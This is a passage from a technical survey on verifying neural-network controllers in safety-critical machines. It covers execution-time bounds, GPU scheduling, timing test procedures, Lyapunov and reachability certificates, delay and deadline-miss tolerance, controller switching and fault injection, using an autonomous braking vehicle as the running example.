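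De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) built *ACETONE*, a tool that takes a trained feed-forward network, in which data pass straight from input to output, and generates C code that performs the same calculation. A separate tool, OTAWA, can then calculate an upper bound on the code's execution time.

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to multicore processors. Their scheduler treats each layer as a task with a known worst-case execution time and each data transfer between cores as a delay. It assigns each layer to a core and sets the execution order before the program runs. Finding the shortest schedule is NP-complete, and for graphs of 50 tasks their solver often hit its one-hour time limit. An approximate method took at most two minutes.

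At runtime, the cores coordinate through flags in shared memory. A core that needs another core's result waits until the flag changes, then copies the data. To bound the whole network's execution time, the researchers add up the layers' bounds on each core. Where cores have to wait for each other, the researchers continue from the slowest core's total.

For an image-recognition network with several parallel branches, going from one core to four cut the computed bound on execution time by only 8%, from 29.0 billion processor cycles to 26.8 billion. Two layers that run before the network branches account for 83% of the total, and the schedule could not split them across cores. In the branched part, the computed gain was 46%.

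The measured times were 2.42 billion cycles on one core and 2.22 billion on four, again a gain of 8%. OTAWA has no model of the test chip, so the researchers computed the bounds for another ARM processor. The computed bounds are about twelve times the measured times, but because the chips differ, this ratio doesn't show how cautious the bounds are. The matching gains are evidence that the scheduling works, but they don't show how close the bound is to the true worst case. In the branching part, the measured gain was 31%, lower than the computed gain. The researchers attribute the difference to cores waiting to write to shared memory.

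The bound is weakest in how it accounts for interference, the slowdown that occurs when cores use the same memory at the same time. The method adds a margin to every worst-case execution time to cover this slowdown, but does not analyse how large the margin must be. In the measurements, the layer that loads the input took 3.4 times as long on four cores as on one. A team would have to justify the margin for its own chip before relying on such a bound for the vehicle's brakes.

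In *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues compared an upper bound on execution time with the measured time on a single processor, Patmos, which is designed to make timing easy to predict. They used a network of about 3 million parameters that removes background noise from speech. The bound was 64.4 million cycles, 2.25 times the measured 28.6 million. Memory access probably accounts for much of the gap. The analysis could not guarantee that any data would already be in the fast cache, and it allowed 36.5 million cycles for fetching data from slower memory.

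A factor of 2.25 is quite acceptable, but predictable hardware tends to be slow. At Patmos's 80 MHz, the bound is 0.8 seconds, while the vehicle's network has 25 ms. *MultiVic* (2025) describes the same trade-off in GPUs, which are fast but not time-predictable, and proposes a predictable multi-core processor designed for neural networks. For now, a team that wants a bound on the network itself will probably have to choose a small one. If the vehicle needs a large network, its design should allow for the network sometimes being late.

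### Making a GPU more regular

Unlike ACETONE, GPU-resident execution keeps the fast hardware and tries to remove the largest source of irregular delays. Normally the main processor detects each new sensor reading, launches the calculation on the GPU, waits for the result and passes it on, so anything that delays the processor delays the output. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), the processor launches a loop on the GPU once. The GPU then checks for new data, runs the network and delivers the output by itself.

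The researchers, who work for NVIDIA, compared GPU-resident execution with conventional control from a reserved processor core while other cores handled heavy disk and memory traffic. Over 50,000 cycles, one image network under conventional control had a median response of 0.8 ms, but its fastest and slowest responses were 98 ms apart. A stall that long would last almost two of the vehicle's cycles, and at 10 m/s the vehicle would travel nearly a metre in that time. Under GPU-resident execution, the gap between the fastest and slowest responses ranged from 9 to 86 µs for five networks. On a quiet machine, though, the two methods had similar slowest responses, so the benefit depends on how busy the main processor is.

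The method requires a fixed share of the GPU for each loop and a locked GPU clock, which deals with the problem found at DIII-D. It doesn't stop loops on the same GPU from competing for memory, and response times varied more when the researchers ran five loops instead of one. The method narrows the range of measured times, but it doesn't give an upper bound because all the figures are observed times.

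In some systems, moving the network to a GPU can be enough to keep latency steady when the main processor is busy. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), a network on the main processor slowed from 14.5 to 73.7 ms when the processor was 75% busy, while the GPU version stayed near 10.6 ms. The late answers were no less accurate, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the delay. At DIII-D, however, the GPU version failed almost as badly as the processor version because the program that launched the calculations could not get enough time on its processor core. The whole path from sensor to output has to be free of competing work.

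Engineers can also partition a GPU. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, found that hardware partitions on an A100 kept a medium-sized network's missed deadlines close to zero while a second network ran beside it. A large network still missed some deadlines at high rates. On a small embedded board, running two networks together drew close to the 20-watt limit, and this heavy load caused the GPU's clock to drop to about half its maximum. The clock drop at DIII-D happened because the GPU had too little work.

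Engineers could do much less testing if they could predict the combined timing from tests of each network alone. This works fairly well on a single processor core. For nine networks at DIII-D, adding up the individual times predicted the 99th percentile to within 20%. Prediction is much less reliable on a shared GPU. *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (Zhao and Georgantas, 2025) reports that one competing job could make another's calculations take about one and a half times as long as usual, and that some predictions of this effect were wrong by more than 60%.

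### Enough throughput, but late answers

Throughput is the number of jobs a processor completes in a given time. Individual jobs can be late even when throughput is sufficient. Suppose the vehicle's processor runs two networks. The obstacle network takes 25 ms and runs every 50 ms. A second network, which detects people close to the vehicle, takes 12 ms and runs every 25 ms. Together they use 25/50 + 12/25 = 98% of the processor's time, so it has enough capacity for both. Each job must finish before the same network's next job is due to start.

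Suppose the processor cannot interrupt a job once it has started. If the obstacle network starts just before the short job is due to start, the short job waits 25 ms, runs for 12 ms and finishes after 37 ms, which is 12 ms past its deadline. The pattern repeats every 50 ms, so every second short job is late. A throughput test would still record 60 completed jobs a second, as many as the vehicle needs.

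The same two networks can also pass a deadline test. If both timers start together and the short job goes first, it runs from 0 to 12 ms and the obstacle network runs from 12 to 37 ms. The next short job, due to start at 25 ms, waits until 37 ms and finishes at 49 ms, one millisecond before its deadline. A team might run this test for a week without seeing a miss. If the two timers then drift apart in service, jobs start missing deadlines even though the software is unchanged.

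If the processor can interrupt the long job, the short job always finishes in 12 ms. The obstacle network waits for at most two short jobs and finishes within 49 ms, leaving one millisecond for switching between them. On hardware that cannot interrupt a job, engineers could split the obstacle network into two parts of 12.5 ms each. The short job then waits at most 12.5 ms and finishes within 24.5 ms. Both solutions work in theory, but the margins are so small that a faster processor or a smaller network would be wiser.

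### What a clean test leaves open

With real-time scheduling, the reconstruction network at DIII-D missed no deadlines in 20,000 cycles. Even if the cycles are independent, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 misses per 10,000 cycles, at 95% confidence. A 1 kHz loop runs 3.6 million cycles an hour, so that rate would mean 540 misses an hour.

The vehicle completes 20,000 cycles in about 17 minutes. A test of that length with no misses cannot rule out a rate of 11 misses an hour, which is 15 times the limit of one miss in 100,000 cycles. To support that limit, the team needs 300,000 independent cycles without a miss, or a little over four hours of driving.

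However, the misses are probably not independent. They tend to come in groups, as they did when the GPU's clock fell, and a cause that lasts for minutes affects thousands of cycles. A four-hour run on one cool morning covers 300,000 cycles but only that morning's temperatures. Several shorter runs at different temperatures and workloads, with restarts in between, are better evidence than one long run of the same total length.

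### A test procedure

For the vehicle, a timing test could go as follows.

1. Install the final compiled network on the computer that the vehicle will use, with the final operating system settings and power limits. Record every version and setting, including real-time priority and whether the clock is locked.
2. Run everything that will share the computer, each program at its real rate. Replay recorded sensor data through the normal input path, so that the test includes the cost of receiving it.
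3. In every cycle, log the scheduled start, the actual start, the time of the output and the number of the cycle it belongs to. Log the clock speed, temperature and power as well, because they may explain a slow cycle later.
4. Begin some runs from a cold start. In others, add heavy disk, memory and processor load, heat the computer to the top of its approved range, and shift the start of each job relative to the others.
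5. Continue until the number of cycles can support the permitted miss rate, which for this network means at least 300,000 without a miss. Spread them over many runs.
6. Report the number of misses, the slowest response and the 99th percentile for each condition separately. An average over all conditions could hide a failure that occurs only when the computer is hot.
7. Find the cause of every miss and of the slowest cycles, even those that met the deadline. A 34 ms response in a quiet run may become a miss under load.
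8. Calculate static bounds for the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller on the same chip, with a justified margin for interference from the network. Add their longest wake-up delay and check that the total fits the cycle.
9. Repeat the test after any change to the network, compiler, drivers, settings or other programs on the computer. Retraining that leaves the network's structure alone will probably not alter its timing much, but a short run is a cheap way to check.

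## Checking that the control loop stays stable

A network can deliver every output on time and still make the vehicle's speed swing back and forth around its target. Whether that happens depends on the vehicle as much as on the network. Suppose the network's output sets the force on the wheels. On a fully loaded vehicle, a speed error of 2 cm/s produces a correction of 0.5 m/s², and the correction grows in proportion to the error. If we ignore delays, one 50 ms cycle changes the speed by 2.5 cm/s, so the error becomes 0.5 cm/s in the other direction. An empty vehicle with half the mass accelerates twice as much under the same force. Its error goes from 2 cm/s to 3 cm/s in the other direction, then to 4.5 cm/s in the original direction, and keeps growing until the motor and brakes reach their limits.

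Stability is a property of the closed loop, which includes the controller, the machine it controls (the plant) and the timing between them, so a network can't be called stable on its own. A team that moves a tested network to another vehicle has to check the loop again, even if the network is identical.

### What a Lyapunov function proves

An equilibrium is a state that the loop stays in unless something disturbs it. For speed control, this is the state in which the speed equals the target. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if a loop that starts near it stays near it and eventually converges to it. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium.

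Engineers can't simulate every starting state, but they can use a Lyapunov function to prove stability instead. It assigns each state a number *V*, a little like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. *V* is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If engineers can prove that *V* falls by at least a fixed fraction in every cycle, the state must approach the equilibrium.

Let *e* be the vehicle's speed minus its target speed, and suppose the network requests an acceleration of −5*e*. After one 50 ms cycle the error is

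*e* + 0.05 × (−5*e*) = 0.75*e*

With *V* = *e*², each cycle multiplies *V* by 0.75², or about 0.56. A vehicle that is 0.5 m/s too fast comes within 0.1 m/s of its target after six cycles, or 0.3 seconds. For a request of −*ke*, *V* falls whenever *k* is between 0 and 40.

A real network will not follow such a simple rule everywhere. Suppose it learned from speed errors of up to 3 m/s, and requests more throttle when the vehicle exceeds its target speed by more than that. *V* then falls only while the error is below 3 m/s. If *V* starts below 9, it keeps falling and cannot reach 9, so the set of states with *V* below 9 lies inside the region of attraction. This set serves as the certificate's region of validity.

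The true stable region may be larger than the certified one, so a state outside the certified region is unproven but not necessarily unstable. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives the example of a neural controller that keeps an iron ball floating at a chosen height. A solver proved the Lyapunov conditions for this controller, but *V* also fell in states outside every region that the method could certify.

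### How engineers find and check a certificate

For one state variable, *e*² is an easy guess. For several variables and a neural controller, engineers usually train a second network to represent *V*, sometimes together with the controller. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out what a verifier then has to prove. Let *g*(*x*) be the state one cycle after state *x*. For every *x* in a chosen box of states with *V*(*x*) < ρ,

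*V*(*g*(*x*)) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(*x*), and *g*(*x*) is still in the box

Here κ is a positive number that sets how fast *V* must fall, and ρ sets the size of the certified region. Without the second condition, the state could jump out of the box while *V* fell, and we know nothing about the states outside the box.

The verifier treats *V*, the controller and the physics as one calculation and puts straight-line bounds on its result over the whole box. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds, it splits the box and tries again on the smaller pieces, where straight lines fit better. A GPU can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. The search ends when it proves the condition, finds a state that violates it, or runs out of time.

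Developers can add a violating state to the training data and train again. This cycle of training and checking often fails without a good starting point, partly because random samples rarely land where they are needed. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the region of attraction found for a pole balancing on a cart filled less than 1% of the training box. The paper's method therefore picks samples deliberately from inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and enlarges the box as it learns. It certified regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than earlier methods did.

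Another way to save work is to make some of the conditions true by design. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network structures that guarantee *V* is positive away from the equilibrium, so there are fewer conditions to verify. The paper leaves systems with more state variables to future work.

Most methods skip a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where *V* is so close to zero that numerical error hides whether it falls. The loop could in principle keep oscillating there, so engineers should check that the neighbourhood is small enough for any such oscillation to be harmless.

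### What researchers have verified so far

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest recent proofs. Its method relies on the fact that a network of ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through) divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. To check that *V* is positive, the method therefore needs only the values of *V* at each region's corners. The slope of *V* is constant within a region, so the only complication in checking the decrease condition is the motion of the controlled system. The regions are independent, so many processor cores can check them in parallel.

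| System | State variables | Neural controller | Regions | Time to train and verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 units | 37 | 11 s |
| Lorenz equations (a simple model of convection) | 3 | None | 10,868 | 43 s |
| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 units | 3,010 | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic in ten linked populations | 10 | None | 107 | 77 s |

The robot arm took by far the longest, although it has fewer state variables than the epidemic and fewer regions than the Lorenz equations. Its motion is complicated, and its controller is a much larger network than the pendulum's. The final check of the arm took only 143 seconds, so most of its 53 minutes went on earlier rounds of training and checking. Two leading general-purpose verifiers did not finish that final check within an hour, even with a GPU.

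These systems are still small. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking such a *V* is co-NP-complete, so in general it is about as hard as verifying a network by itself. For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports guarantees for up to five dimensions.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) proved contraction for a quadrotor drone model with ten state variables, which means that any two paths of the system move closer together over time. Training the controller and verifying the region took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation. The method checks one matrix for each combination of signs of the state variables, so ten variables require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, checks. A more obvious method would need 2¹⁰⁰. Each extra variable still doubles the number of checks,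 and 30 variables would need about a billion. The guarantee also applies only while the drone stays in the verified region, and the contraction condition alone does not ensure that it stays there.

A certificate also applies only to the model of the plant used in the proof. In the annual verification contest, Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark in which a neural controller stabilises a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. The benchmark models the quadrotor's motion with a small network trained to approximate the real equations, because this makes the problem easier for verifiers. A proof then covers the approximation, and someone has to bound the difference between it and the real quadrotor's motion.

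### Where the system can go in a fixed time

A control loop can be stable and still let a vehicle hit an obstacle. For example, a controller that should stop the vehicle two metres short of the obstacle might overshoot by three metres, then back up to the right place. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, also object to relying on stability, because a stable car may still swerve out of its lane before it settles. They propose measuring how far the system can stray from its ideal path within a fixed time.

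Reachability analysis calculates such limits. It starts with a set of possible states and computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system could reach one cycle later. Repeating the step gives a bound for each later cycle.

Suppose the vehicle is between 20.0 and 20.2 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 9.9 to 10.1 m/s, and the network may request anything from full braking to full throttle. After one cycle, the speed is between 9.65 and 10.2 m/s and the distance between 19.49 and 19.71 metres. After one second, the speed is between 4.9 and 12.1 m/s and the distance between 8.9 and 12.8 metres. In the worst case, the vehicle is travelling at 12.1 m/s with 8.9 metres left and needs 14.6 metres to stop.

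This bound is useless because it allows for one second of full throttle. A network verifier can tighten it by bounding the network's output in those states. If the verifier proves that the network always brakes at 1 m/s² or harder, the worst case after one second is 9.1 m/s with 10.4 metres left. The vehicle then needs 8.3 metres to stop, so it still has enough room.

As the tutorial by Li and colleagues explains, exact reachable sets are generally intractable for neural controllers, so tools compute larger sets that contain them and are easier to compute. If the larger set stays clear of the obstacle, so does the vehicle. If it touches the obstacle, the danger may be real or may come from the approximation. The approximation error tends to accumulate from one cycle to the next, so reachability analysis works best over short periods. It proves nothing about what happens after the last cycle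 analyzed, so the vehicle also needs a Lyapunov function, which has no time limit. A Lyapunov function can't replace reachability analysis because it gives no direct bound on the distance to an obstacle.

### How much delay the loop tolerates

The calculations so far assumed that commands take effect immediately. In the vehicle, the brakes reach full force 80 ms after sensing starts. The actuators also hold each command for 50 ms, which adds an average delay of 25 ms, for a total of about 105 ms.

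For a linear loop, engineers can calculate the longest tolerable delay from two numbers. At the crossover frequency, an oscillation comes back from one trip around the loop at the same size. The phase margin is the extra lag at that frequency that would make the oscillation sustain itself. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians at frequency ω, so

delay margin = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency

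Suppose that, before counting any delay, the speed loop has a crossover frequency of 5 rad/s and a phase margin of 45°, or 0.785 radians. Its delay margin is 0.785/5 = 0.157 seconds, or 157 ms. The actual delay is 105 ms, so the loop is stable. A more aggressive controller with a crossover frequency of 10 rad/s and the same phase margin has a delay margin of only 79 ms, so the same 105 ms delay would make the speed oscillate more and more widely, even though every output meets its deadline.

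The first controller passes, but the delay uses up 30° of its 45° phase margin. With only 15° left, the speed overshoots the target before it settles. The requirement to settle within two seconds needs a separate test. One more cycle of delay would bring the total to 155 ms, only 2 ms below the stability limit.

These figures hold only for the loop linearised at one operating point, such as 10 m/s on level ground with a given load. A neural network may respond gently to errors at one speed and sharply at another, which changes the crossover frequency. An empty vehicle also responds more strongly than a loaded one. Engineers should therefore repeat the calculation across the operating envelope. Even then, it covers only small deviations around each point they checked, not errors large enough to push the brakes and motor to their limits.

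Engineers can include the delay in a Lyapunov certificate by adding past commands to the state. Xu and colleagues do this with one past command for delays of up to one cycle. The vehicle needs two because, in each cycle, the brakes carry out the command from two cycles ago for the first 30 ms and the command from one cycle ago for the last 20 ms. The state now has three numbers: the speed error and the last two commands.

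For the simple rule that requests −*ke*, the delay lowers the limit on *k* from 40 to about 15.6. A controller with *k* = 20 would remove the whole error in one cycle if there were no delay, but with the delay, the error is nearly 1.8 times its original size after eight cycles and still growing. The proofs by Yarbrough and colleagues use models in which the controller responds instantly, so they would need a similar extension to apply to a real machine.

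Learned controllers are especially prone to this problem if they train in a simulator without delays. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, warns that training in a delayed environment without accounting for the delay often produces oscillations. The most direct remedy is again to give the network its recent observations and commands as inputs. This makes training harder as the delay gets longer, and it does not prove that the loop is stable.

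### When some outputs miss their deadlines

After a missed deadline, the usual choices are to hold the last command or to send zero, and neither is always better. If the vehicle is braking fully, holding is safer, because sending zero releases the brakes for a cycle and adds half a metre to the stopping distance at 10 m/s. If the last command was full throttle, sending zero is safer.

The computer also needs a rule for handling a late job. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) describes two common rules. "Kill" ends the job at its deadline, while "skip-next" lets it finish during the next cycle and skips the job that should have run then. Skip-next keeps the work already done, but the result is based on older measurements.

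An average miss rate is not enough to prove stability. The vehicle's limit of one miss in 100,000 cycles would allow ten misses in a row once every million cycles, and the vehicle travels five metres in those ten cycles. Engineers therefore use weakly-hard constraints, of the form "at most *m* misses in any *K* consecutive cycles". The notation varies between papers. Xu and colleagues count the outputs that arrive on time, so their (1, 5) constraint allows four misses in five cycles.

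If the pattern of misses repeats and is known in advance, engineers can combine the effects of its cycles to check whether the whole pattern shrinks the error. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) uses such a test for linear loops that hold the last command. The pattern is rarely known in practice, so *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) bounds how much the error can shrink or grow in a normal cycle and in a skipped one, then averages the two bounds, weighted by how often each kind of cycle may occur.

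For example, suppose a normal cycle multiplies a suitable measure of the error by at most 0.75, and a missed cycle by at most 1.2. With one miss in every five cycles, the error measure is multiplied by at most 0.75⁴ × 1.2 ≈ 0.38 over the five cycles, so the loop is stable. With four misses in every five, the bound is 0.75 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 1.56, which is above 1, so the proof fails. The loop might still be stable, because the bound uses the worst case for every cycle.

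Timing tests can make it plausible that the network meets the constraint, but a simple counter can enforce it. If the network misses more than *m* of the last *K* deadlines, the switch takes control away from it. Even a loop that passes the stability check may stray too far before it settles, because a miss during an emergency manoeuvre does more harm than one at a steady speed. Xu and colleagues therefore bound how far the system can deviate from its ideal path under all permitted patterns of misses.

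Results for neural controllers are more limited. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives stability conditions for controllers that receive measurements at irregular times and hold each command until the next one. The plant is linear apart from a bounded uncertainty, and the example is a simulated inverted pendulum. The timing is irregular because a rule decides when to send a new measurement. Accidental misses do not follow such a rule, so the conditions would not automatically cover them.

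Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, prove stability for constant delays of any length. Their method requires a positive system, one whose state variables stay at or above zero if they start there. The amounts of liquid in connected tanks meet this condition, but the vehicle's speed error can be negative. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, drop that requirement and certify groups of vehicles and drones that receive each other's data late. However, they assume that each vehicle senses and acts without delay, so their method does not cover the 80 ms delay in the running example. Alves Neto still lists stability certification among the field's open problems.

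### Switching between stable controllers

Two controllers that each keep a machine stable on their own can make it unstable when authority passes back and forth between them. For example, a system might have two errors, *p* and *q*. In each cycle, controller A halves both errors but also adds twice the old *q* to *p*. Controller B halves both but adds twice the old *p* to *q*. If either controller keeps authority, both errors eventually shrink toward zero. But if they alternate every cycle, each increases the error that the other reduces. Starting with A and with both errors at 1, the larger error grows to 2.5, then 5.3, 11.1 and 23.6.

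Slower switching solves the problem. If each controller keeps authority for at least five cycles, every turn reduces the combined error √(*p*² + *q*²) by at least 37%, whatever the errors were at the start of the turn. This minimum period is called the dwell time.

The general condition uses a Lyapunov function for each controller. Suppose each function falls to at most a fraction *r* of its value in every cycle while its own controller has authority, and is never more than μ times the other function in the same state. A switch can then raise the relevant value by a factor of at most μ, and *n* cycles without switching multiply it by at most *rⁿ*. The loop is stable if

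μ*rⁿ* < 1, or *n* > ln μ / ln(1/*r*)

With *r* = 0.9 and μ = 4, the dwell time is 14 cycles, or 0.7 seconds. The state must also stay inside both certified regions. If a single function decreases under both controllers, μ is 1 and the system can switch between them at any time, so looking for such a function first is worthwhile.

A dwell time can conflict with safety, because a fallback controller cannot wait 0.7 seconds when the network outputs a dangerous command. The rule therefore has to be one-sided, so that the fallback may take over at any time but must then keep authority for longer. In the worst case, the network has authority too briefly to reduce the error, and the two switches multiply the value by μ², or 16. The fallback then needs 27 cycles, about 1.35 seconds, before it returns authority.

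The condition also assumes that both controllers have the same equilibrium. This is reasonable for two controllers that hold a plasma in the same shape, but the vehicle's fallback is full braking, whose equilibrium is a standstill. Switching between the network and the fallback could make the vehicle brake and accelerate repeatedly without settling at any speed. It would still stop before the obstacle, because the stopping-distance proof covers this case. A minimum braking period would reduce the lurching, which could otherwise shift the load or wear out the brakes.

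## Testing how the component fails

Timing and stability tests show how the network behaves when it works. Even when the network fails, as it sometimes will, the vehicle must stop before the obstacle. Engineers therefore list the ways the network's output can go wrong, decide how to detect and handle each one, and then cause the failures deliberately rather than wait for them to happen.

| Failure | Effect on the vehicle | Detector | Response |
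|---|---|---|---|
| No output | The actuators hold the last command for another half metre per cycle | A timer that expires before the end of the cycle | The switch sends the fallback controller's braking command |
| Late output | The command fits an earlier position | A time stamp past the deadline | Discard the output and treat it as missing |
| Frozen output | An old command repeats, for example full throttle | A cycle number that stays the same, or a constant command while the inputs change | The fallback controller brakes |
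| Invalid number | The actuators behave unpredictably | A check that accepts only −5 to 2 m/s² | Discard the output and brake |
| Plausible but wrong output | The vehicle brakes too late or too gently | A stopping-distance check that uses a separate sensor | The fallback controller brakes at the edge of the recoverable region |
| Slow drift | The error grows until the vehicle brakes too late | Comparison with a second sensor or a known distance | Lower the speed limit and recalibrate |
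| Oscillation between commands | The vehicle lurches and its brakes wear out | A count of changes between braking and accelerating | The fallback controller keeps authority for a minimum period |

The checks for missing, late and invalid outputs take a few lines of code but are easy to get wrong. An invalid output is often NaN ("not a number"), the result of a calculation such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number is false. A check that rejects requests above 2 or below −5 m/s² therefore lets NaN through, while a check that accepts only requests between those limits stops it.

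*AgriSense* (2026) reports a similar gap in the software for a simulated greenhouse robot. A check on the inputs to the robot's neural interface rejected all 52 test inputs that were missing, stale or out of step with each other, but accepted all 64 that contained non-finite or extreme numbers. A separate guard on the robot's commands rejected all 90 faults in its own test, so testing only the guard would have missed the gap in the input check.

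Checking the cycle numbers on outputs does not catch a frozen input. If the camera image freezes, the network still runs every cycle and its outputs carry the right cycle numbers, but they all describe the same old image. The inputs therefore need time stamps too.

### Why plausible wrong outputs are the hardest to catch

If the network requests braking of 1 m/s² when the vehicle needs 5 m/s², the output is still on time, new and within limits. To detect the error directly, the monitor would have to compute the correct braking itself, and engineers often use a network because no simpler program can do that.

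For commands, the monitor can check the vehicle's state instead. At 10 m/s, the switch must act by the time the obstacle is 11.8 metres away. That distance covers 130 ms of full throttle before the brakes respond, followed by braking to a full stop. The monitor only has to compare the distance to the obstacle with this threshold, so it does not matter why the network failed to brake.

This solution fails if the monitor gets its distance estimate from the same faulty network. With the five-metre error from the earlier example, the switch would act only 6.8 metres from the obstacle, too late for the vehicle to stop.

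Hardware faults can also produce wrong answers that arrive on time. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) simulated 100,000 radiation-induced faults per scenario in a neural network chip for satellites. In the unprotected chip, most control-circuit faults that had a visible effect led to incorrect results. Only a minority made the chip hang, which a timer would catch.

Slow drift is hard to detect because each output looks fine. If the distance estimate drifts upward by one centimetre per second, it shifts by half a millimetre per cycle, and a check for sudden jumps never triggers. After 100 seconds the estimate is a metre too large, which is enough to cause a collision.

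### Injecting faults step by step

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and recording what the system does. For the vehicle, the team would start in simulation and then repeat the most informative cases on a test track with a soft obstacle.

1. Run the approach without a fault, and keep the log for comparison.
2. Corrupt the sensor inputs. Freeze the distance reading, add noise, shift it by a metre, or let it drift. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes a set of robot faults that includes gradual ones, such as a fading battery, as well as sudden ones, such as a joint that shuts down.
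3. Delay some outputs by 5, 10 and 50 ms, and drop others. Replay an old output, once with its old cycle number and once with a new one.
4. Starve the processor by running other programs on the network's core, since heavy load made one DIII-D network miss almost every deadline.
5. Leave the operating envelope. Wet the floor, drive at 12 m/s, remove the load or turn off the lights, first one at a time and then in pairs.
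6. Repeat each fault at several distances from the obstacle.
7. Check in the log that the intended fault actually reached the software.
8. Record when the fault began, when the monitor detected it, when the switch acted and when the brakes reached full force. Record the vehicle's speed and distance at each of these times.

The distance matters because whether a fault causes a crash can depend on when it occurs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that detection and response must both finish before the hazard becomes unrecoverable. If the network's output sticks at full throttle 20 metres from the obstacle, full braking can still prevent a collision if it starts within 0.67 seconds. At 12 metres, it must start within 0.14 seconds, barely more than the 0.13 seconds the vehicle may need to respond. A detector that waits one extra cycle to confirm the fault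 would pass the test at 20 metres, but at 12 metres the vehicle would crash unless another check triggered the switch first.

*Alpha* (2026) shows why it is worth checking that the fault arrived. In this study of robot arms that a language model directs, the researchers requested sensor delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds. The software had not stored enough past observations to supply them, so the position error was exactly 2.5 centimetres in every run. The researchers had therefore run the same test three times instead of testing three levels of severity. They noticed and reported this, but a team that looked only at the requested delays would have concluded that the robot could cope with 1.5 seconds.

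### What injected faults have revealed

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a wheeled delivery robot strays before a fallback controller brings it back. The robot has to stay within one metre of its path, and its control cycle is 50 ms, like the vehicle's. In each cycle, the switch predicts where the main controller's command would take the robot. If the predicted state is outside the recoverable region, the fallback controller takes over.

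The injected fault reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The researchers first simulated a robot that moved exactly as their model predicted, and let the switch choose between two fallback controllers. Across 1,000 runs, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from the path when a fallback took over, and at most 0.71 metres. It was never more than 0.97 metres away at any point, just inside the limit.

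They then used Gazebo, a more realistic simulator, and added wheel slip and sensor noise. The table shows the worst deviation in 30 runs, ten at each of three settings for returning authority to the main controller.

| How far ahead the switch predicts | Slower fallback (1.0 m/s) | Faster fallback (1.5 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 1.94 m | 3.28 m |
| 2 cycles (0.10 s) | 1.64 m | 1.69 m |
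| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 1.09 m | 1.22 m |
| 10 cycles (0.50 s) | 0.70 m | 0.81 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.46 m |

Predicting one cycle ahead was enough in the ideal model, but in Gazebo the robot strayed more than three times as far as the limit allowed. The recoverable region was still calculated correctly for the model, but the model didn't account for the simulated robot slipping. Predicting half a second ahead restored safety, but it took authority away from the main controller earlier.

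The main controller in these simulations was a conventional path follower, so they tested the switch and the fallback rather than how neural networks fail. Reversed steering is also a crude fault. But the researchers later used the arrangement on a physical robot with a controller that had learned by imitation.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) studied plausible wrong outputs by altering the information that a simulated car's perception system passed to its control software. The car had to cross a street through a gap between five approaching vehicles. The team ran 18,356 simulations and injected errors into 9,661 of them.

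Missed vehicles, blind regions, errors in direction, and delays of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds all significantly increased the odds of a collision. So did phantom vehicles, which might seem harmless if they only make the car more cautious. The vehicle's team should therefore also test unnecessary braking, for example with another vehicle close behind.

Another injected error multiplied every approaching vehicle's distance from the intersection by the same wrong factor throughout a run. The car then passed significantly closer to other vehicles, but the odds of a collision did not increase significantly. A test that counted only collisions would have missed the smaller safety margin. The results come from one intersection and from errors the researchers designed, so they do not indicate how often a real perception network makes such errors.

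Tests on real machines are usually smaller. Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of their rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms cycle. They also doubled the network's speed commands, so the rover drove faster than it had in the network's training. It still reached the end of the corridor, but it weaved from side to side and came close enough to the walls for the monitor to limit its speed. Leaving the operating envelope had made the rover oscillate, which shows that an injected fault can cause a different failure from the one the team expected.

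### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Many plausible but wrong outputs come from inputs unlike the training data. An out-of-distribution detector tries to recognise these inputs. Some detectors use the network's confidence. Others measure how far the input is from the training examples in the network's internal representation, or how much several separately trained networks disagree. A detector can also predict the next measurement and treat a large prediction error as a warning, as Grosvenor and colleagues do for objects in orbit.

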